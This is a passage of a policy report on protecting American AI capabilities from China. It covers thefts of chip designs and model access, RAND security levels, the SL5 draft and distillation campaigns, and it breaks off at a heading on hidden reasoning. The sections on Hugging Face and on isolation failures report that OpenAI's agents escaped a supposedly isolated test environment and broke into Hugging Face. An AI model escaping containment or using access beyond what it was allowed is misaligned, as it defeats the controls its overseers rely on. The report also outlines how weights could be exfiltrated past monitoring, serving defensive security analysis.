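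Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centers inside the United States. According to the National Law Review, the new control does not cover these chips, however many a Chinese company rents, because they have never been exported. American investigators can reach the operators of these data centers more easily than operators in Johor, but the law does not require them to apply for a license before renting out the chips.

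## Recorded thefts of AI designs, code and model data

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia gains computing power, but it still needs a good model or the methods for training one. Thieves have taken designs and technical details from American AI companies. It is much less clear whether anyone has taken a leading model. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. The closest case since then is a break-in at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and customizes models for other businesses. In October 2026, criminals accessed some of its customers' unfinished models.

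### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer designs

The fullest public account of a theft from an AI company comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about Google's supercomputing data centers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's TPUs (the AI chips it designs for itself), a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, later alleged more than 1,000, and presented evidence involving over 2,000 pages.

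The published descriptions don't mention model weights. But designs like these, much like stolen algorithms, could weaken chip export controls by helping users get more work out of each chip, including Chinese ones.

Ding was looking for business in China while he still worked at Google. A start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In one document, Zhisuan wrote of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors say an intern used Ding's Google badge while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at the office.

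Google discovered Ding's uploads about 19 months after they began. According to the 2024 indictment, he avoided immediate detection by pasting text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Google spotted a separate upload in December 2023, but Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

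In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that from May 2022 to April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent program toward the end of 2023.

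On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, well above the standard range of zero to six months. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

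The remaining convictions establish that Ding stole the designs, but not that any Chinese company built anything with them. The partial acquittal shows how hard it is to prove a link to the Chinese government, even with many documents and a defendant who founded a company in China. A count of espionage convictions will therefore probably miss some thefts that benefit Beijing.

### Insiders at other companies

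In August 2025, the AI developer xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI says he took the files in July, which would mean the company noticed within weeks.

The same month, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets from TSMC's two-nanometer process, its most advanced at the time. The prosecutors said a former TSMC engineer had obtained the secrets from former colleagues to help his new employer, Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment. TSMC said its routine monitoring had caught the activity. In South Korea, prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with taking memory-chip processes to CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer. That case is more directly relevant to the export controls because AI chips need large amounts of fast memory.

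The alleged beneficiaries in the xAI and TSMC cases were American and Japanese companies. Engineers change jobs often, and some take files to impress a new employer, whether or not it is Chinese. The total number of trade-secret cases in the industry would therefore overstate how much leaks to China.

### Outside intruders

In early 2023, an intruder stole details of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed the incident in July 2024 and reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

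The distinction between insiders and outsiders is less clear in an April 2026 case. Bloomberg reported that unauthorized users had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had released only to selected partners such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* says the company confirmed the next day that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems.

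Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek summary of the Bloomberg report, says the users belonged to a private online group that looks for unreleased models. They reportedly used credentials linked to someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed where to find Mythos from the way Anthropic hosts similar models. They had been using it since the day it was announced, about two weeks earlier, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. A source said the group wanted to experiment with the model, not to cause harm.

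The group could query Mythos but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't copy its weights. Anthropic could therefore end the group's access by closing the account, which wouldn't stop someone who had the weights. The company said it had found no sign that the intrusion affected its own systems. But two weeks with a model that finds unknown software flaws could be very useful to an attacker, and hobbyists got in with a contractor's login and some guesswork.

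Lohn told the congressional commission that a leak of Anthropic's source code in spring 2026 had exposed a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. Anyone trying to copy the product could then look for a way around that defense.

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and compromised internal datasets and credentials. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, the company's monitoring system detected the attack, and its staff analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face could tell that the attack was carried out by autonomous AI but not which model was used. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI took ten days to say so, according to James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

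Hugging Face had detailed records of the attack but learned who was responsible only when the company behind it came forward. A foreign intelligence service would not come forward, which is a good reason to be cautious about OpenAI's belief in 2023 that its intruder had no ties to a government.

### Unfinished models at Fireworks AI

Many companies keep private models on other firms' servers. In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz tested Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, which all host models. They got into all three and reached "millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code", one of the researchers said in TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The firms fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them, but a thief who found them first could have copied private models.

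In October 2026, criminals reached some of the AI designs, code or model data held by Fireworks AI. On 6 October, the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. In its first notice, the company said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). On 24 October, an intruder used a break-in at a cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run unauthorized work on them, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

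Fireworks said in an update on 9 November that its investigation of the first breach had found that the intruders "impacted" customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account, lists unfinished model weights among the data the intruders accessed.

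Access to a file does not prove that anyone copied it, and Fireworks' word "impacted" does not make clear whether anyone did. The models may also have been of modest value. Notion, one of the affected customers, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, and an unfinished model on such a service may be a customized version of one that anyone can download. The case is therefore not a confirmed weight theft, and it does not involve a leading developer's own model. It does show that early assurances can be unreliable, since Fireworks first reported "no evidence" of access to models and took a month to reach its later finding.

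### Why the LLaMA leak was different

In February 2023, Meta announced a set of models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights.

Meta had already sent the weights to many people outside the company and relied on their promise not to pass them on, so nobody had to break in to leak them. The leak was also a poor example of a loss to a rival country, because American and Chinese developers got the files at the same time. Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July. In a similar leak in January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral posted a copy of one of Mistral's older models.

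Both leaks became known immediately because the leakers wanted others to have the files. A spy would keep a stolen model secret, so these leaks don't show whether companies would notice espionage.

### How long thefts went unnoticed

| Case | What the intruder took or used | Time until the victim noticed | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Supercomputer designs | About 19 months | About 21 months |
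| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Technical discussions | Not published | More than a year |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Use of the model | Not published | About two weeks |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Credentials and internal datasets | Days | Within a week |
| Fireworks AI, second breach | Customer data | Same day | 16 days |

Google took by far the longest to notice, and Ding was an employee copying documents that his job allowed him to read. The intruders at Hugging Face and Fireworks were much easier to notice because they ran programs on machines they weren't authorized to use. The xAI and TSMC cases suggest that companies can catch insiders more quickly than Google did, although the details of those cases come largely from the companies and prosecutors.

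The table includes only discovered thefts, so it leaves out recent ones that are still undetected and makes detection look faster than it is. A theft that began in June 2025 and stayed hidden as long as Ding's would be discovered in January 2027, more than a year after the international report's finding.

### What the lack of a confirmed weight theft shows

Suppose, using invented figures, that victims detect half of all thefts of model weights and publicly confirm one in five of those they detect. Each theft then has a 10% chance of entering the public record. If there had been three thefts, the chance of seeing no confirmed case would be 0.9³, or about 73%. With twenty thefts, it would be about 12%. On these assumptions, the lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence against frequent theft but very weak evidence against a few thefts.

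Good defenses may explain some of it. Weights are harder to move than documents because the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and a sudden transfer of that size should stand out on a well-monitored network. But a thief could spread the transfer over thirty days, which would require an average of only about 3 megabits a second, roughly what one video stream uses.

Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year. Fireworks had to deal with customers whose data the intruders had reached, but a developer that loses only its own model may have no customers to notify. Lohn calls the incident-reporting requirements in the California and New York AI laws generic. Under California's law, a theft of weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, which a quiet theft by a foreign government might never do. Even companies that report a break-in may say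 little about it. When Hugging Face disclosed in 2024 that someone might have accessed secrets on its platform, it did not say how many users were affected or where the intruder came from, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*.

Thieves may also have easier options, such as downloading good open-weight models for free, training on another model's answers, or stealing the keys that customers use to run models over the internet. Key theft, known as LLMjacking, has become a business. Wiz counted at least 14 AI development and hosting platforms that disclosed security incidents in October and early November 2026, according to Infobae. In one case that Wiz traced, someone tested a stolen key within half an hour, kept checking it for several days, and then used it to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The victim pays for the computing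 power, and the thief can resell the access without owning any chips.

According to Greig, Fireworks considers its own breaches part of this wave. If so, criminals who could reach unfinished models mainly wanted keys. A foreign intelligence service has more reason to want the weights, because the developer can close a stolen account at any time and may be able to see the questions sent through it.

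## Assessments and tests of AI companies' security

Known thefts reveal little about the security of companies with no known thefts. Evidence about those companies comes from experts' judgments, the companies' own accounts of their security, and tests. Much of it uses a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company's level depends on which attackers it could probably stop from stealing its model weights.

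### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and sorted 38 ways of stealing a model's weights into nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorized code or using stolen passwords. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other unusual ways into a network, physical break-ins, tampering through suppliers, and bribing, blackmailing or planting employees. Some methods are cheap; RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong protection against one group of attacks does not make up for weak protection against another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

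RAND defined each class of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), kept the same definitions.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some of what the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Use multifactor login, restrict access, update software |
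| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keep weights only on servers, log their use, guard data centers |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee's access | Let staff use weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Limit outgoing data in hardware, vet investors |
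| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, supervise everyone who enters |

The levels are cumulative. SL3 requires two independent layers of defense, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. RAND also makes weaker claims about the top of the scale, saying that an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs but that a company at SL5 could only "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority operations.

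Even a company with good defenses may lose its weights if a state keeps trying. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year. If a company's defenses stopped 95% of these operations (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts by a state would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Where the experts disagreed

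RAND's lists of measures are based on expert opinion about what each level needs, not on data about how often companies with those measures had thefts. RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, which would mean an ordinary company could protect its weights from Chinese intelligence without changing much about how it works. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's most important operations, in which case even SL5 would be expensive and ineffective.

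The experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting access to the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 100 kilobits a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about two and a half years, by which time it would probably be out of date. But the limit has to be high enough to let the model's answers out. If 10,000 users each receive 200 characters a second, the answers total two megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief who could disguise the weights as answers could copy the whole model in about six days. A strict limit is therefore much more useful for a research system with few users than for a popular product, which may be why some experts thought the measure incredibly useful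 and others thought it ineffective.

### The time needed to reach SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve Security Level 5 (SL5). Engineers still had to develop some of the necessary equipment, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND said some of the work could take years but did not give a date for achieving SL5.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit working with AI companies, data centers and government specialists, wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of choosing to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts the first requirements, concentrating on those that companies have to plan years ahead, such as special buildings and hardware. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse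 all of it.

Under the draft, the weights would stay in "enclaves", each in a single building and on a network with no outside connection. Staff would have to use encrypted drives to move large amounts of data between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might rule out training one model across several distant sites. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service without the government's help.

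The isolated network is for training models and using them inside the company, so a company can't keep a model there and also sell access to it over the internet. The draft's reasoning is that the most valuable future models will do AI research for their developer, which will have less need to sell access to them. That may be right, but today's AI companies depend on customers, and RAND thought that serving them at SL5 would require further research. For at least the next few years, a company that sold its best model widely would have to accept a lower level of protection.

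### Methods are harder to protect than weights

RAND's scale originally covered only weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to training methods and designs, using a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts, and found 44 ways to steal such information. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and an important idea may be short enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

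The experts worried most about people, both careless employees and spies. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. The intruder who read OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 got information about the company's methods. Methods can also leak within a company, since a coding assistant with access to all the code may reveal parts of it to employees who aren't supposed to see them.

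Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think leading AI companies may already follow most of the practices in the lower levels of protection for methods. The two highest levels could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which would make it harder to work and probably harder to recruit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods. A company's claim about how well it protects its weights therefore does not show that it protects its methods equally well.

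### What Anthropic claims, and what it leaves out

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such efforts are voluntary. The security claim in Anthropic's framework depends heavily on what it excludes.

In May 2025, Anthropic put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections into effect. It described the security part as protecting its model weights against attackers other than states. The company limited how much data could leave its systems and began requiring two people to authorize sensitive actions. An earlier plan had also included planting fake weights to catch intruders, ending permanent high-level access to the real ones, and searching offices for listening devices. Anthropic expected that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

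The same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's summary, the revised standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Under the policy, insiders count as sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access.

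ASL-3 therefore covers less than RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. RAND's definition includes insiders as senior as a leading member of the research team. ASL-3 wouldn't cover an Anthropic employee who had the kind of access to the weights that Linwei Ding had to Google's designs. Anthropic may still do a lot to stop such an employee, but it doesn't claim that its defenses are good enough.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and fund research into defenses against the best-resourced attackers, regardless of what other companies do. The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate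 AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit unconditionally to following these industry recommendations if other companies do not.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had previously promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind less careful developers. This argument has some merit for security, since a thief who can't get one leading model may steal a similar one from a competitor. But it is weak when one company has a model that nobody else can match, as Anthropic seemed to have with Mythos in April 2026, because that company's own security then determines whether the capability gets out.

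Anthropic's firm claim covers criminals and other private attackers. Even if it is entirely accurate, it provides little assurance against China's state hackers, who matter most to the export controls and are among the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

Outsiders also can't easily check the claim. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic corrected an earlier risk assessment in August 2026 and disclosed that a few contractors at outside firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. This may be the unauthorized access to Mythos that Bloomberg reported in April. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had taken any weights. Its willingness to publish the correction is a good sign, but it learned about the contractors from an outside tip, not from its own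 monitoring.

### Judging companies from outside

In *Security*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart, who led work on the SL5 draft, gave a rough estimate of leading AI companies' security levels. She thought most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and perhaps a few of the most advanced were starting on parts of SL4. She said no company had stated this publicly. Thiergart has worked with engineers from these companies, so she is probably better informed than most outsiders, but she was giving a personal impression of the industry as a whole. If she is right, a typical company could stop an opportunistic hacker but might not stop a determined criminal group or a dishonest employee.

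Ratings based on companies' published documents tend to favor a company that describes its defenses in detail over an equally secure one that says little. RAND's SL4 security measures include treating details of the security around the weights as sensitive, so a company could lose points for following them.

An independent auditor with access to the company's systems could avoid much of this problem. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among the field's needs, and specifications for expert break-in tests second in cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits and tests to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. One of Irregular's founders also helped write RAND's original study. The recommendation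 is still sensible, but buyers should know that some of the people who define good security also sell assessments of it.

Break-in tests are the most direct evidence, because the tester either gets in or does not. When Wiz's researchers broke into three model-hosting companies in 2024, they showed that a thief could have too. Such tests don't show how often thieves succeed or how secure companies are on average, since researchers choose targets where they expect to find weaknesses. A failed break-in is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a small team that finds no way in after several weeks has done only about as much as an SL2 or SL3 attacker would, while a state could spend years on the same target.

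### Protected hardware

A company can encrypt its weights in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls the server may then be able to copy them from its memory. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware, which is meant to keep them secret even from the machine's operator. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this would be a major improvement, though it was not yet ready for everyday use. In 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still ranked confidential computing fourth among the field's most important needs.

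Thiergart and colleagues identify weaknesses in current hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's central processor, a different chip, to keep memory separated and check code. If an attacker defeats the central processor's protection, the AI chip can't keep the weights safe by itself. Current systems also can't stop an attacker from combining individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data.

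Manufacturers of commercial AI chips also don't claim to protect against physical attacks, in which someone opens the server and tampers with it or reads the signals passing between its parts. An attacker would need to get into the data center or recruit someone who works there, which is difficult for a distant criminal but realistic for an intelligence service. A developer that keeps its weights in someone else's data center therefore has to rely on the owner's guards and staff checks as well as on the chip.

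These judgments are about the hardware's design and don't show that anyone has stolen a model this way. They suggest that the problem will last, because a manufacturer can correct a software flaw with an update but needs years to build new security features into a chip. One possible approach is Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that lets the AI chip protect its own memory without trusting the central processor.

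### The isolation failures of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unplanned test of how well an AI company could isolate a system. OpenAI had been evaluating the agents that carried it out in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the outside. The failure is weak evidence about how easily someone could steal OpenAI's weights, because a test environment is not a store of weights and the agents already had permission to run programs inside it, which an outside thief would first have to obtain. But it is good evidence that a developer can wrongly believe a system is isolated, and isolation is the main protection for weights at SL5. The SL5 draft treats an AI model that tries to escape or sabotage research as a kind of insider, and many defenses against spies should help against it too. However, the draft's first version contains no measures specifically for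 that danger.

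## Copying a model through its answers

A developer can get the abilities of another company's model without stealing the weights. As a customer, it can train its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies and officials accuse Chinese companies of secretly distilling American models against the sellers' terms.

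### How distillation works

The developer starts with a "student", a model it has already trained or one that anyone can download. It writes questions about the skill it wants, such as repairing software, sends them to a stronger "teacher" model, and throws out answers that fail a check, for instance code that doesn't run. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers piece by piece. After enough examples, the student answers new questions in a similar way to the teacher.

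Many models write out intermediate steps, called reasoning, before they answer. These steps are especially valuable because a student that learns to predict them learns how to work through a problem. The teacher can also score the student's repeated attempts at a task, and training then makes the better attempts more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude models in this way.

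Copying a model through its answers doesn't move its weights off the seller's servers or ship any chips, but export law could still apply to the answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law controls certain technical information whether a person or a machine wrote it, and that the company running the model is probably the exporter. The law would cover an answer containing a controlled missile design, for example. But people who copy models this way mostly ask for ordinary code and reasoning, so a rule applied to each answer separately would stop little, even if millions of answers together pass on a valuable ability.

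### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on 30 September.

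| Accused company | Accuser | Period | Exchanges or requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Anthropic | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic | 20 days, March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | Anthropic | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
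| Moonshot AI | Anthropic | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Anthropic | 17 days, June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic | 14 days, July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| People linked to Moonshot AI, and others | OpenAI | July 2026 | 16,000 |

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same users. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

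The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much training data a company obtained. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The count also excludes the conversations with Claude that SenseTime bought from other people.

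OpenAI's figure is much smaller because it includes only requests that tried to extract hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the requests came from more than 4,000 users and did not necessarily succeed. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the operators were working together.

### Official accusations and the replies

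In April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

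The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China extracts American AI capabilities through "industrial-scale fraud". The committee's evidence that particular developers distilled models comes largely from American AI companies, but the committee also describes the market that resells access to models. One reseller, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller ones and handles over $1 million of usage a day. Another, CloseAI, advertises distillation as a use of its service.

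China's embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. China's commerce ministry called the September accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In July, Moonshot denied using distillation to create its Kimi K3 model. The three companies accused in February had not replied when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime too.

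Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls. The government isn't a fully independent source, because both companies share their findings with it. Outsiders can't check who controlled the accounts without records that the companies keep private.

Outsiders can check that distillation happens and that the methods work. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese companies and universities openly describe training on American models' answers (reported in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages. In July 2026, security researchers showed that they could recover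 hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. This makes the three companies' description of the technique credible but does not show who used it against them.

### How much ability the student gains

A small number of examples can teach a model a narrow skill. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Before this training, the Qwen model solved 8 of 30 problems from a difficult American mathematics contest. Afterward it solved 15, and 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer. Gemini solved 18. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. When the researchers used all 59,000 examples they had collected, training took 394 chip-hours and the model solved 16 problems, only one more than with 1,000 examples.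 A company that collects a hundred times as many exchanges may therefore gain much less than a hundred times the benefit.

In its 2025 paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek reported that a small model learned far more by distillation from a strong teacher than from its own attempts. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights, trained on 800,000 examples produced with R1, scored 72.6% on the same contest, compared with R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of that size by trial and error, it scored 47%. DeepSeek owned R1 and could see all its reasoning, while a company distilling Claude or GPT usually doesn't have that access.

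Broad knowledge is harder to copy this way. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models had mostly copied its style and improved little or not at all on tasks that the training examples barely covered. Starting with a larger model helped more than adding examples.

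These experiments used older and smaller models than the ones now in dispute. Anthropic says its research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and using software tools, from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also says a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that hardly mention those subjects, while the teacher model's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has not published the measurements behind these claims, so outsiders can't compare them with the older results.

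### Whether distillation explains how close Chinese models are

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The experiments support a more limited claim than Washington's. In the Gemini experiment, distillation took 7 chip-hours, but the student, a Qwen model, was already capable. Alibaba had trained that generation of Qwen on up to 18 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, training a model with 32 billion weights on that much text takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or some 2.5 million hours on an H100 working at 40% of its peak. Even 100 billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 1% of the training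 text. Distillation cannot explain how Chinese companies built the underlying models, but it could explain a good part of their performance in mathematics and coding, where the last stage of training makes a large difference.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 by 20 July 2026, and the large bursts of requests that OpenAI reported came on 24 and 25 July, so data extracted in those bursts can't have helped to train that model. Moonshot could still have used earlier exchanges with Claude, so the timing doesn't prove that its denial is true.

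A better test would be to cut off the answers and see whether Chinese models fall behind. Anthropic's recent defenses might have provided that test, but Chinese developers apparently found another model to copy. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. The report rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has published records that would confirm it.

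### Identity checks and rate limits

Sellers can require customers to prove who they are, but distillers often buy access from resellers who open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Anthropic says one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's pools of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic now demands proof of identity from accounts that look suspicious. Stricter checks on everyone would hinder resellers but also put off honest customers, a trade-off Toner (2026) described to the Senate.

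Limiting how many questions each account can ask does little against a large network of accounts. At the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, more than 3,500 accounts produced about 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. An honest customer's coding program can make that many requests in a day. OpenAI reported requests that averaged only four per user. Sellers have to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one question.

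Neither method works against a distiller who buys conversations from someone else. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, identifies this route as particularly difficult to block. The original customer may have been legitimate, and the seller of the model may never deal with the distiller.

### Hiding the reasoning

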